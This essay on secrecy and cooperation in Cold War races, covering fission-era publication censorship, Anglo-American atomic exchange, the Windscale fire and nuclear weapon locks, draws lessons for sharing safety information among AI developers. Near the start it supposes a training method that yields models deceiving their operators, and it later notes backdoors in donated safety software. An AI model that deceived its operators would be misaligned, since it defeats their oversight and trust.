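# Secrecy and cooperation in technology races: nuclear, cryptographic and space history, and what it suggests for advanced AI

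## What rivals can share, and what sharing costs them

A technology race is a contest in which each side gains by reaching a capability before the other, which puts speed in conflict with caution. The Cold War included races over nuclear weapons, secret codes and spaceflight. The competitors held a good deal of safety-relevant information, meaning information that, if shared, would lower the chance or the harm of an accident, an unauthorized use or an attack. They sometimes shared it with one another, but at other times they kept it secret at some risk to both sides.

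Companies and governments are racing to build transformative AI, AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Suppose one developer finds that a widely used training method produces models that deceive their operators. Warning its competitors could prevent an accident that hurts everyone, but it could also help a competitor get ahead.

Governments have started to plan for such warnings. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up what both governments called a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In an interview reported in Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wants each government to notify the other when something goes wrong with AI. He also described American AI development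 as a "hard scramble to the frontier." By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or which incidents would count, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Frontier developers, the companies and laboratories that build the most capable AI models of their time, are in a similar position. OpenAI is working on safety with its top competitors, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

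Racing increases the need for warnings and makes them harder to give. In the standard model of a race, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarizes, each competitor can lower its level of safety to improve its chance of finishing first, and each cut encourages the others to cut too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would leave less time for safety research and make it much harder for the United States and China to do that research together.

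What two parties can share, and what they lose by sharing it, depends largely on whether they are rivals, allies or both. Rivals compete for the capability, and neither minds much if the other is harmed, as long as the harm doesn't spread to its own side. Allies pursue a common aim and count some of each other's losses as their own. Many pairs are both. Britain and the United States worked on the atomic bomb together while each thought about its position after the war, and the AI companies that discuss safety with one another also sell to the same customers. Allies who also compete have better reasons to share than pure rivals do, but they still have something to lose by it.

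### Five kinds of information

"Sharing information" covers acts with very different consequences, so it helps to separate what a party might share.

- Progress information is knowledge of how far a competitor has got, as distinct from how it got there. Example: a rumor that another laboratory has finished training a much larger model.
- Capability know-how helps its holder build or improve the contested technology. Example: a working method for enriching uranium.
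- A protective technique is a device or method whose main effect is to prevent accidents or unauthorized use. Example: the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that stops anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorization.
- An accident report is an account of what went wrong and why. Example: a reactor operator's finding that a stuck valve misled the crew.
- Knowledge of weaknesses is knowledge of where a system can fail or give way to an attacker. Example: the discovery that a foreign embassy reuses its cipher keys.

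Progress information can change what a competitor does, even though it contains no method and so seems the mildest of these. For example, OpenAI began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere, according to the company's own report, cited in Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026).

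Keeping quiet about a weakness also brings a continuing benefit, whereas keeping other kinds of knowledge secret only avoids giving something away. A government that finds a hole in a rival's cipher can read the rival's messages for as long as it keeps the discovery secret.

The kinds also overlap, because a technique that testers use for protection can give someone else capability know-how. Developers and governments test models for dangerous abilities, and *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a proposal for exchanges among government AI safety institutes, places the detailed test methods in a "gray area." Sharing them would let more institutes test models, but a leak could help a malicious actor draw out the abilities that the tests look for. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) urges the same caution about elicitation techniques, which testers use to get a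 model to show what it can do.

### Shared harm, spillover and tacit knowledge

The main reason to help a competitor avoid an accident is shared harm, which is damage from one party's accident that also falls on its competitors. Radioactive fallout crosses borders, and an accidental missile launch may start a war that neither side wanted. An accident at one company can also lead a government to restrict the whole industry. Bessent made a similar point about AI when he told Axios that Chinese models "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones, without guardrails, can go anywhere in the world.

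Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, list several reasons why rivals cooperate on strategic technology. Most involve harm that both sides want to avoid. Rivals may face risks that no single actor can manage. The side that leads in a technology may give its rival a safety device because the leader is safer when both have one. Rivals may also want fewer surprises, as with the Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. A separate motive is to share costs, as the partners in the International Space Station did when they split the work of building a capability they all wanted.

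Shared harm gives rivals a reason to share safety information, but sharing can also cause spillover, where the information helps a rival with the contested capability. A well-known example in AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its later behavior. Developers use it to make models safer, but Bucknall and colleagues note that it also improves the models' performance. They distinguish the worry that joint safety research might advance AI capabilities everywhere from the worry that it might advance a rival's capabilities relative to one's own. Only a relative gain changes who wins the race, though a general advance may bring dangerous systems sooner for everybody.

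How much a rival gains beyond what was meant to be shared depends partly on tacit knowledge, the skill that people cannot fully write down and pass on mainly by working together. A competitor who obtains a document without that skill may get little use from it, so a written warning can be less risky to give than it looks. But if a protective technique itself depends on tacit skill, the recipient needs more than the document. Engineers from the two sides then have to work together in person, and they will learn other things about each other's systems.

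Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination from collaboration. Parties coordinate when they agree on goals and pursue them separately, as 27 nations and the European Union did when their ministers signed a statement on AI in Seoul. Parties collaborate when they do the work jointly, as the American and British AI safety institutes did in a shared testing exercise. Parties that only coordinate pass on hardly any of the tacit knowledge they would share by collaborating.

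### A rule for deciding whether to share

These considerations fit into one comparison. A party that cares only about its own interests should share a piece of safety-relevant information if

Sharing safety knowledge with a rival is worthwhile when it reduces the sharer's expected losses from accidents by more than the expected competitive loss plus the political damage from sharing. The reduction in accident losses is the fall in the rival's accident probability multiplied by what the sharer would itself lose in such an accident. The competitive loss is the rise in the rival's chance of winning multiplied by the value of winning.

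The left side is the benefit that arises because the harm is shared, and the first term on the right is the loss from spillover. Political cost is the backlash leaders face from legislators, allies and investors for helping a competitor at all.

The value of winning is how much better it is to finish first than to have a rival finish first, which can be much less than the value of the technology. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* uses a quantity called enmity for this. At an enmity of 0, a firm values a competitor's safe success as much as its own, and at 1 it places no value on a competitor's success. Close allies have low enmity, so spillover does them little harm.

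To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose the information would cut the rival's accident probability from 3% to 1%. Such an accident would do 100 units of harm to the holder, winning is worth 100 units, and the political harm from sharing is 0.5 units.

| | Spillover of 1 percentage point | Spillover of 3 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of sharing | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | 0.02 × 100 = 2 |
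| Cost of sharing | 0.01 × 100 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.03 × 100 + 0.5 = 3.5 |
| Decision | Share | Withhold |

The break-even spillover is 1.5 points, but nobody in a real race could estimate a rival's chance of winning to within a point or two, so two sensible advisers with the same information could recommend opposite things. The other quantities matter as much. If the holder would lose only 50 in the accident, the benefit drops to 1 and no longer justifies even the smaller spillover. If the political cost rises above 2, the holder withholds even information with no spillover.

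Under the rule, the holder considers only its own loss, so it may withhold information even when sharing would benefit the two sides overall. Suppose the rival would lose 500 in its own accident. The information is then worth 10 to the rival (0.02 × 500), but with a three-point spillover the holder withholds it because sharing would leave the holder 1.5 worse off. The rival could in principle offer something in return, but it would need to know roughly what it was getting, and the holder may give the information away by explaining it.

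Ding derives a condition of nearly the same form for AI. In Ding's model, a laboratory can warn outside defenders, such as the people who maintain vulnerable software, but a competitor also sees the warning. The laboratory warns only if its own accident loss, multiplied by the net reduction in risk, is at least the cost of reporting plus the expected competitive loss, minus any outside reward. The reduction is net because the competitor may speed up in response, and hurry causes accidents. In Ding's numerical illustration, the defenders' work lowers the accident probability by 3 percentage points and a hurrying competitor raises it by 4, so the warning reduces risk only if the chance that the competitor hurries is below 75%. The basic rule omits this reaction, so its left side should use the fall in accident probability that remains after the competitor has reacted.

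### What the rule leaves out

The rule describes the holder's decision to share information, but the recipient also has to believe it. A competitor trying to slow a rival down would say "Your design is dangerous" even if it were false, and donated safety software could contain a backdoor. Bucknall and colleagues mention the danger of backdoors in infrastructure that rivals build together. Distrust reduces the benefit of sharing more than it reduces the spillover, because a suspicious recipient can ignore the advice and still learn from it. In the invented example, if the rival has only an even chance of acting on the information, the expected benefit falls from 2 to 1, and the holder should withhold it even at the smaller spillover.

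The problem is worse for alerts sent during an emergency. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article described by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that Washington and Beijing have no shared criteria for when to notify each other of an AI incident and no common understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Some information is also hard to share even when both sides want to. Bucknall and colleagues attribute the sharing of early PAL designs with the Soviet Union partly to the designs' simplicity, which let American officials explain the device without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a study with a similar finding, that more complex nuclear safety technologies require close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust because each side risks exposing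 secrets. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management protocols and incident reporting instead.

Sharing an incident report, however, can reveal something that the report does not contain. A laboratory that reports a dangerous ability in its model also tells everyone that it has a model with that ability. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* warned in 2023 that test results shared before a product's release could tip off competitors, who might rush their releases and spend less time on safety. Ding builds a model around this effect. In it, a warning certifies only that a hazard exists, but a competitor may still speed up, because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects and the warning is therefore evidence that the sender's project is advanced.

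There is little evidence so far that this happens in practice. Ding's leading example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing," which suggests that at least one competitor took it as advertising. But the announcement included benchmark results as well as the warning, and Ding concedes that public records cannot establish whether it changed OpenAI's release schedule. In the Navier–Stokes episode, a company did react quickly to news of a competitor's progress, but that news was a rumor about mathematics and had nothing to do with safety.

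### Which historical cases can test the rule

A historical episode is useful here if it meets three conditions. First, the parties, or at least the camps they belonged to, competed over a capability they thought important. Second, one party had information that could have made another safer. Third, enough documents or testimony survive to establish what that party shared, what it withheld and, ideally, why. Most of the episodes that meet these conditions come from the history of nuclear weapons, secret codes and spaceflight, which together cover all five kinds of information.

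Two groups of cases fit the description of a race between rivals only loosely. Operators of civilian nuclear reactors were not racing each other, but they worked in hostile blocs, and an accident in one bloc could contaminate the other. They are therefore the best available source on sharing accident reports. In public encryption, the parties were intelligence agencies and outside researchers, often citizens of the same country. They disagreed about who should know of weaknesses in codes that both used, and AI developers may well face a similar disagreement.

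The comparison should include refusals as well as exchanges, because successful exchanges alone would prove that rivals can share but wouldn't show when they don't. Even with refusals included, the surviving record is a skewed sample. A warning that an official considered and dropped usually leaves no trace, and governments have hidden some of the help they gave as carefully as the help they refused. Nobody knows which kind of secret is more common, so we can't estimate how often competitors share by counting the known cases.

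## Atomic secrets among scientists and allies, 1939–1958

Physicists were the first to argue about atomic secrecy, and at the start no government directed them. In the winter of 1938–39 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, with the exiled physicist Lise Meitner, discovered that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it, a process called fission. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split other nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might drive a power plant or a bomb.

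Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. He had patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Weart (1976) recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that in 1935 Szilárd suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. His British colleagues thought the physics was unworkable and that secrecy was alien to science.

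The discovery of fission made a nuclear chain reaction plausible. Szilárd took his case to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, whose first answer was "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility. When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what "remote" meant, Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent was not remote if they might die of it.

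### Why the French published

On February 2, 1939, Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was the most likely to look for neutrons from fission. The letter mentioned bombs but mostly explained that a cable might follow if physicists in New York agreed to keep their results secret. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot but didn't mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, Joliot and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in *Nature* in March that fission does release neutrons.

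Szilárd and Fermi had found the same thing and had asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers. On March 31 Szilárd's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose a wider arrangement. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who discovered what and when, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a group in Washington, D.C. agreed to withhold its future papers. The French replied that the proposal was "very reasonable" but came too late. After one more exchange, the French decided to publish everything.

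Weart reconstructs their reasons from letters and interviews. Joliot believed in open science, and his group thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If somebody broke it, the French would lose the credit and perhaps the money for their work on nuclear power. They expected copies of the papers to reach Germany anyway. They had also read a news report that the Washington group had already announced the crucial neutrons. The report was wrong, because that group had seen only a few late neutrons from the debris of fission, too few to sustain a chain reaction.

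Columbia gave up partly because of another false report. Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois knew the results and concluded that they had leaked, but Szilárd had told the physicist about them under a promise of secrecy.

In April 1939 French physicists published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). George Thomson then warned the British government, and two groups of German physicists wrote to ministries in Berlin. The French were probably right that German scientists already understood what fission might mean, but the paper helped bring fission to the German government's attention.

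### How American journals came to hold papers back

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. A letter from Albert Einstein led President Roosevelt to set up a committee on uranium, but the committee did little. At one of its meetings in April 1940, the only advice Szilárd could get was that physicists might censor themselves.

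He had already withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis. In May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element that could also fission. The element was plutonium, and Weart calls Turner's paper the prescription for the easiest route to a bomb. On June 15 the *Physical Review* printed a letter by two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of that process but hadn't noticed its connection with fission.

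Protests came from as far away as Britain. By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who sat on a National Research Council committee, had begun writing to journal editors to propose that authors submit papers on fission to a committee. Sensitive papers would go to a small circle of readers and be published later with their original dates. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

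Breit's plan, like the one the French had turned down, protected credit for discoveries. But his came from a member of the National Academy of Sciences and covered only one country, and by then the German army was overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier.

Scientists can only withhold what they recognize as dangerous, and they had already published other sensitive papers. Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Birmingham, had published a method for calculating a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction, and later recalled wondering whether he should have. He and Otto Frisch used the method to show that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium rather than tons. Two Soviet physicists used the same paper to reach a figure of 10 kilograms, as the historian David Holloway explains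 in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018).

### The graphite figure

The best-known claim that this censorship succeeded concerns a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The practical choices were heavy water, which was very scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson made the measurement and found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilárd asked Fermi to keep the result secret. Fermi lost his temper, but the head of his department sided with Szilárd, and the result stayed unpublished.

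In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured a much higher absorption than Fermi had, and the Germans gave up on graphite. In the usual account, which *Piles of piles* (2020) repeats, Bothe's result left them dependent on heavy water from Norway, a supply that Allied bombers and commandos kept disrupting. Weart argues that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

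Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the wartime reports and reject this account. Both teams measured how far neutrons traveled through graphite before it absorbed them, and then calculated the absorption from

σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

Here L is the distance traveled (the diffusion length), N is the number of atoms in a given volume, and σₐ and σₛ are measures of how likely an atom is to absorb or deflect a neutron, respectively. Both teams put σₛ at about 4 barns, but the modern value is 4.93, so both overstated the absorption by roughly a fifth. Park and colleagues corrected the figures and compared the graphites. Boron is the most important impurity because it absorbs neutrons so strongly.

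| Material | Absorption, corrected (thousandths of a barn) | Impurities, as equivalent boron (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, tested by Bothe | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Ordinary American electrode graphite (AGX) | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer graphite | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AGOT graphite, made for the first reactor | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | none |

The Siemens graphite that Bothe tested really was poor. A German theorist had calculated that a reactor could tolerate an absorption of at most 7.8, and the graphite was barely below that limit. Bothe mistakenly attributed most of the absorption to carbon itself, when a large part came from boron that he had good reason to think wasn't there.

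Fermi's secret figure of 3.0 would have exposed that mistake, even though it was probably so close to the true value by luck. But the Germans had other ways to find the mistake. Werner Heisenberg had predicted a value of 3 in 1939, and Wilhelm Hanle found the boron within months of Bothe's experiment. By February 1942 the German army knew about the impurities and still judged that nobody could make purer carbon in practice. The Americans could, because that winter they had come across an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and could give the graphite order the highest wartime priority. Germany had lost its imports of American coke in January 1940 and needed what coke it had for steel.

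So the unpublished number probably made little difference. The best argument for the older view is that a correct diagnosis in 1940 might have sent the Germans looking for better graphite sooner. After the war, a Siemens manager claimed that the firm could have supplied a purer grade that year, but only in small quantities, and the Americans wanted 250 tons of low-boron graphite for their first full-scale attempt. Katja Grace's history of Szilárd's efforts, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarizes, similarly concludes that the whole campaign probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

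### Flerov's inference and the race with Germany

Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had reason to follow the American journals because in 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had published in the *Physical Review* their discovery that uranium sometimes splits without a neutron to trigger it. According to the bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books, the result was of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists. By early 1942 Flerov could find nothing about fission in recent American, British or German journals, and he concluded, correctly, that physicists abroad were working on it in secret. He wrote to Stalin in April, after officials had ignored his earlier letters.

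The censors had kept methods out of print, but the absence of papers was itself evidence of progress. It's less clear that this changed anything. Pais (1990), in *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, quotes a veteran of the Soviet project who thought Flerov's letter may have played some role. Soviet intelligence had a much better source. In October 1941, one of its agents in London had sent Moscow the official British finding that a bomb was feasible. Nobody acted on that either. Moscow was fighting off the German army, and Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that such good information was a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after also receiving reports of German work. The reviewer of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books doubts that the letter would have been enough without the intelligence.

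Germany was the country that Allied scientists feared most, but its army had given up the uranium work before Flerov wrote to Stalin. In February 1942, when it was clear that the war would be long, Army Ordnance reviewed the work, decided that it couldn't affect the outcome and handed it to a civilian agency. The physicists kept trying to build a reactor, in a project that employed perhaps 1,000 people in all. The Allies didn't know this. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, cost about 0.4% of US national income in its peak year. Its intelligence officers became convinced that Germany had no bomb only in November 1944, when they read papers captured in Strasbourg.

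The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. The German and American projects were comparable and had achieved similar results until the summer of 1942, according to the historian Mark Walker, writing for the Deutsches Museum. The Germans were also guessing about their rivals, and Heisenberg kept his funding partly by arguing that the Americans were probably working on the same thing. Walker thinks Heisenberg was hoping to learn how far the Americans had got when he visited the Danish physicist Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941.

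Better information about the German bomb program might have slowed the Allies in 1942, before they had built their large production plants. Later it would have done less, because the Allied project continued even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left on grounds of conscience once the German threat had gone. The Germans could not have supplied the information themselves, because telling a wartime enemy that they had no bomb would have invited attack, and the Allies would have had no reason to believe them.

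### Spies and the Smyth Report

Stalin was much better informed about the Manhattan Project than the Allies were about Germany's nuclear program. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports that spies passed about 10,000 pages of technical material to the Soviet Union. The most important spies were Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had taken refuge in Britain, and Ted Hall, a 19-year-old American. Each supplied the design of the plutonium bomb. Having a second source made it less likely that the design was American disinformation, which mattered because the Soviet project's leaders had reason to fear execution if the first test failed. Soviet scientists still checked everything before testing a copy of the American bomb in August 1949.

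*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without spies. The spies shortened that time and also weakened a second American safeguard, control of uranium ore. The Western allies had bought most of the high-quality ore they knew of, which made it hard for the Soviets to produce a uranium bomb. The stolen design let them build a plutonium bomb instead, and their poorer ore was good enough for that.

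The Americans also gave away a good deal openly. Five days after Hiroshima, the government published the Smyth Report, its official account of how the bomb project had worked. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted to separate what people could discuss from what they couldn't, and he thought the real secrets were the advanced technical details. His critics thought a rival would save more time by learning the general outline, meaning which methods had worked and how large the plants had to be. The historian Michael Gordin judges the critics more right than wrong. Soviet engineers used the report as a guide to the problems they would have to solve.

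### Bohr's proposal and the Baruch Plan

Bohr escaped from Denmark in 1943 and joined the Allied bomb project. In 1944 he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the project before anyone used the bomb, but without handing over designs. He reasoned that the Western monopoly couldn't last and that an early approach might win trust, whereas any offer made once the bomb existed would look like a threat. He also thought the shared danger might give all countries a reason to cooperate. Churchill disliked both the idea and Bohr. In September he and Roosevelt rejected the proposal and ordered inquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

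By the rule in the previous section, Bohr's proposal would have given up little, because it would have disclosed progress information, which Stalin already had from his spies. Holloway says that he began his research sympathetic to Bohr but ended up unconvinced that the proposal would have worked. He believes that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb regardless and might well have taken the news as a threat. He still thinks Truman should have spoken frankly at the Potsdam conference in July 1945, as his own advisers had recommended, because it might have reduced the bomb's damage to later relations. Truman mentioned only a weapon of unusual destructive force, and Stalin's interpreter remembered Stalin nodding and saying nothing.

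Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that for ten months after Hiroshima, the United States and the Soviet Union held no talks on what the bomb meant for them, apart from agreeing to set up a United Nations commission. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented that commission with the American plan. An international authority would control uranium and run all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. By the end of the year the plan had effectively failed.

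In a 2021 study summarized in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Zaidi and Dafoe list excessive secrecy among the causes of the failure, along with growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty and American domestic politics. They find that secrecy can seriously damage both an organization's own deliberation and the trust that cooperation needs. Secrecy limited deliberation in this case because few officials knew enough about the bomb before August 1945 to debate how to control it. Truman himself received a full briefing only after he became president that April.

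The effect of secrecy on Soviet trust is harder to establish. Stalin suspected that international control was a device to make the American monopoly permanent, and by Holloway's account he would have refused the Baruch Plan even without its clause on the veto. More openness in 1944 might have improved the discussion in Washington and London, but it probably wouldn't have persuaded the Soviet Union to sign an agreement.

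### Britain and the United States, 1940–1946

Britain and the United States had to decide how much to tell each other. Britain was fighting alone and needed American factories, so in September 1940 Sir Henry Tizard led a British mission to Washington that gave away some of the country's most valuable military secrets, including a new device for generating radar waves. One member, the physicist John Cockcroft, also discussed the British work on uranium.

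In mid-1941 Britain was ahead of the United States in work on the bomb. That July its MAUD Committee, set up to check Frisch and Peierls's calculation, reported that about 25 pounds of enriched uranium would make a bomb and that a country could build one in two or three years. The British gave the report to American scientists that summer. In October Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, briefed Roosevelt on the bomb. Roosevelt told him to go ahead, and also suggested to Churchill that the two countries work together. The British were slow to respond, partly because they had the lead and doubted American security.

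Within a year the Americans had overtaken the British and had much less to gain from an exchange. In January 1943 James Conant, Bush's deputy, told the British that they would receive only information they could use in the current war, which excluded most of what they wanted. Many Americans suspected that Britain wanted a commercial advantage after the war. They also worried about the foreign-born scientists in the British project and about a September 1942 agreement under which Britain exchanged scientific information with the Soviet Union, as *Sonia and the Quebec Agreement* describes.

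After Churchill had complained to Roosevelt for months, talks in London in July 1943 cleared the way for the Quebec Agreement, which the two leaders signed on August 19. Neither country would use the bomb against the other, and each needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to pass information to third parties. Britain let the American president decide what commercial benefit it would get after the war. People working on the same part of the project could exchange information fully, but sharing information about the design and operation of large plants required special arrangements. In practice, this let British scientists into Los Alamos, where the project designed the bombs, but kept them out of Hanford, where it made plutonium in large graphite reactors.

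Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos, was a Soviet spy. The Americans had been right to worry that secrets would reach Moscow through Britain, as the MAUD report already had. But the secrets leaked through spies, not through the official exchange agreement that had alarmed the Americans. There were also Soviet spies among the Americans, including Hall.

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would continue full cooperation on atomic energy after the war. Congress did not know of this agreement when it debated how to control atomic energy in 1946. During the debate, news broke that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist in Canada, had spied for the Soviet Union. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 barred the government from sharing atomic information with any other country, and Britain lost its access.

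### The fire at Windscale

Britain continued alone and built two plutonium reactors, the Windscale piles, on the coast of northwest England. They started up in 1950 and 1951. Both used graphite as the moderator and air as the coolant, and La Radioactivité's *Windscale accident* attributes the October 1957 fire in Pile No. 1 to these two features. Because the Americans had stopped sharing reactor information, the fire is a good test of whether secrecy between allies made people less safe.

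*Windscale Accident* (Ragheb, 2017) explains that neutrons passing through graphite knock carbon atoms out of place, leaving vacancies in the crystal and stray atoms lodged between the others. The displaced atoms store energy. When the graphite gets warm enough, they slip back and release it as heat, which warms the graphite nearby and releases more. In a reactor that runs hot, most of the damage heals as it forms. The Windscale piles ran cool, so operators periodically had to release the energy on purpose by heating the core until the release sustained itself.

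The Americans had known of the effect since 1942, when Eugene Wigner, after whom it is named, predicted it while helping to design the Hanford reactors. The British never got to study those reactors, so the builders of Windscale started with much less knowledge of how graphite behaves under long irradiation. They learned some of this in 1952, when a pile unexpectedly heated up while it was shut down.

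By 1957, however, the British knew about the stored energy and how to release it. *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (Hampshire, 2025) describes the releases as routine by then. The basic science was no longer secret either, since American and British scientists had presented papers on radiation damage in graphite at a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955.

The fire began during one of these releases. On October 7 the operators heated the core, and the next morning, with most of it apparently cooling, they heated it again. On October 10 the temperature was still rising. They turned on the fans to cool the pile, but the air fed a fire that had probably been burning for two days. They tried to put it out with more air, then carbon dioxide, and finally water, which risked a hydrogen explosion. About 11 tons of uranium were burning, and the fire died down only after they shut off the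 fans. Filters on the chimneys, which Cockcroft had insisted on and engineers had called his "follies," caught much of the radioactive material.

An official inquiry under the physicist William Penney blamed the second heating, which the operators had applied too soon and too fast. To avoid that mistake, they needed to know where this core got hottest and how long a release took to spread through it. American data on graphite might have made them more cautious, and advice from people who ran air-cooled reactors in the United States could have helped, but no American had operated these piles. They would have learned the most from better instruments at Windscale, where the thermometers were not placed to measure the hottest parts of the core during a release.

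American secrecy also doesn't explain why the British chose air cooling. Hampshire explains that they considered water but rejected it because a loss of water could force an evacuation, and they didn't have enough empty land for that. So fuller exchange would probably have reduced the chance of a fire but not eliminated it.

A stronger argument is that secrecy contributed indirectly, by making Britain hurry. Britain built the piles quickly without American help, and in 1957 it was pushing them hard to make material for a hydrogen bomb, partly to convince Washington that it was worth having as a partner again. But Britain would have hurried anyway. According to La Radioactivité, it had decided on a plutonium program in 1945, before Congress passed the act, because it wanted to remain a great power.

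The effort to restore the exchange also led Britain to hide what had gone wrong at Windscale. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan feared that Penney's full report would help American opponents of renewed cooperation, so he published only a summary of its findings. The full text became public in 1988. The accident damaged the American nuclear industry anyway. In 1969, while preparing to answer critics of nuclear power, US Atomic Energy Commission chairman Glenn Seaborg complained to a journalist, "They always go back to Windscale." The journalist later recalled the remark in Nuclear Engineering International.

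Macmillan got his agreement. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, a few days before the fire, and the shock made American leaders more eager to pool scientific work with their allies. In the summer of 1958 Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act, and on July 3 the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which allowed them to exchange weapon designs. The amended law allowed this only with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own weapons. Britain had tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, so sharing American secrets would no longer give it a new capability. France hadn't yet tested a bomb and didn't qualify, and the help that Washington later gave it had to be kept secret.

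## Locks on nuclear weapons: what Washington told Moscow, Paris, Beijing and Islamabad

The 1958 amendment let the United States exchange weapon designs with Britain and, in practice, with nobody else. American officials still had reasons to help other governments keep their weapons from exploding by accident or falling into the wrong hands. Over the next fifty years they gave some help to the Soviet Union, France, China, Pakistan and Russia, but inconsistently. In 1962 they told the Soviet Union, an enemy, about the permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock for nuclear weapons, yet in the 1990s they declined to give a later version of the PAL to China, with which they were on much better terms.

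### How the locks work

Americans developed the locks because they were worried about their allies. Around 1960 a team that included Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, inspected American nuclear weapons at bases in Europe. On runways in Germany and Turkey, the team saw aircraft ready to take off with nuclear weapons on board and a German or Turkish pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When one sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to leave without permission, Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

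In a 1961 memo, Agnew described a better safeguard: a small decoder deep inside the weapon, with a cable running to a connector near the surface. The decoder would interrupt the arming circuits until someone sent the right code through the connector. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered a crash program to fit such locks to nuclear weapons in Europe, according to The President and the Bomb's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (2018).

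By 1975 American forces had several kinds of PAL, which the government defined as "electro-mechanical supplements to the administrative controls" over the weapons (quoted in *NSA, Categories of DOE Designed PAL Systems*, The President and the Bomb). Categories A and B were switches that took a single four-digit code. With Category B, a pilot could enter the code from the cockpit. Category D accepted any of six six-digit codes, so commanders could release one group of weapons and keep the others locked. The later Category F took a twelve-digit code. Some older weapons had only a mechanical combination lock, as about half the American nuclear weapons in Europe still did in 1981.

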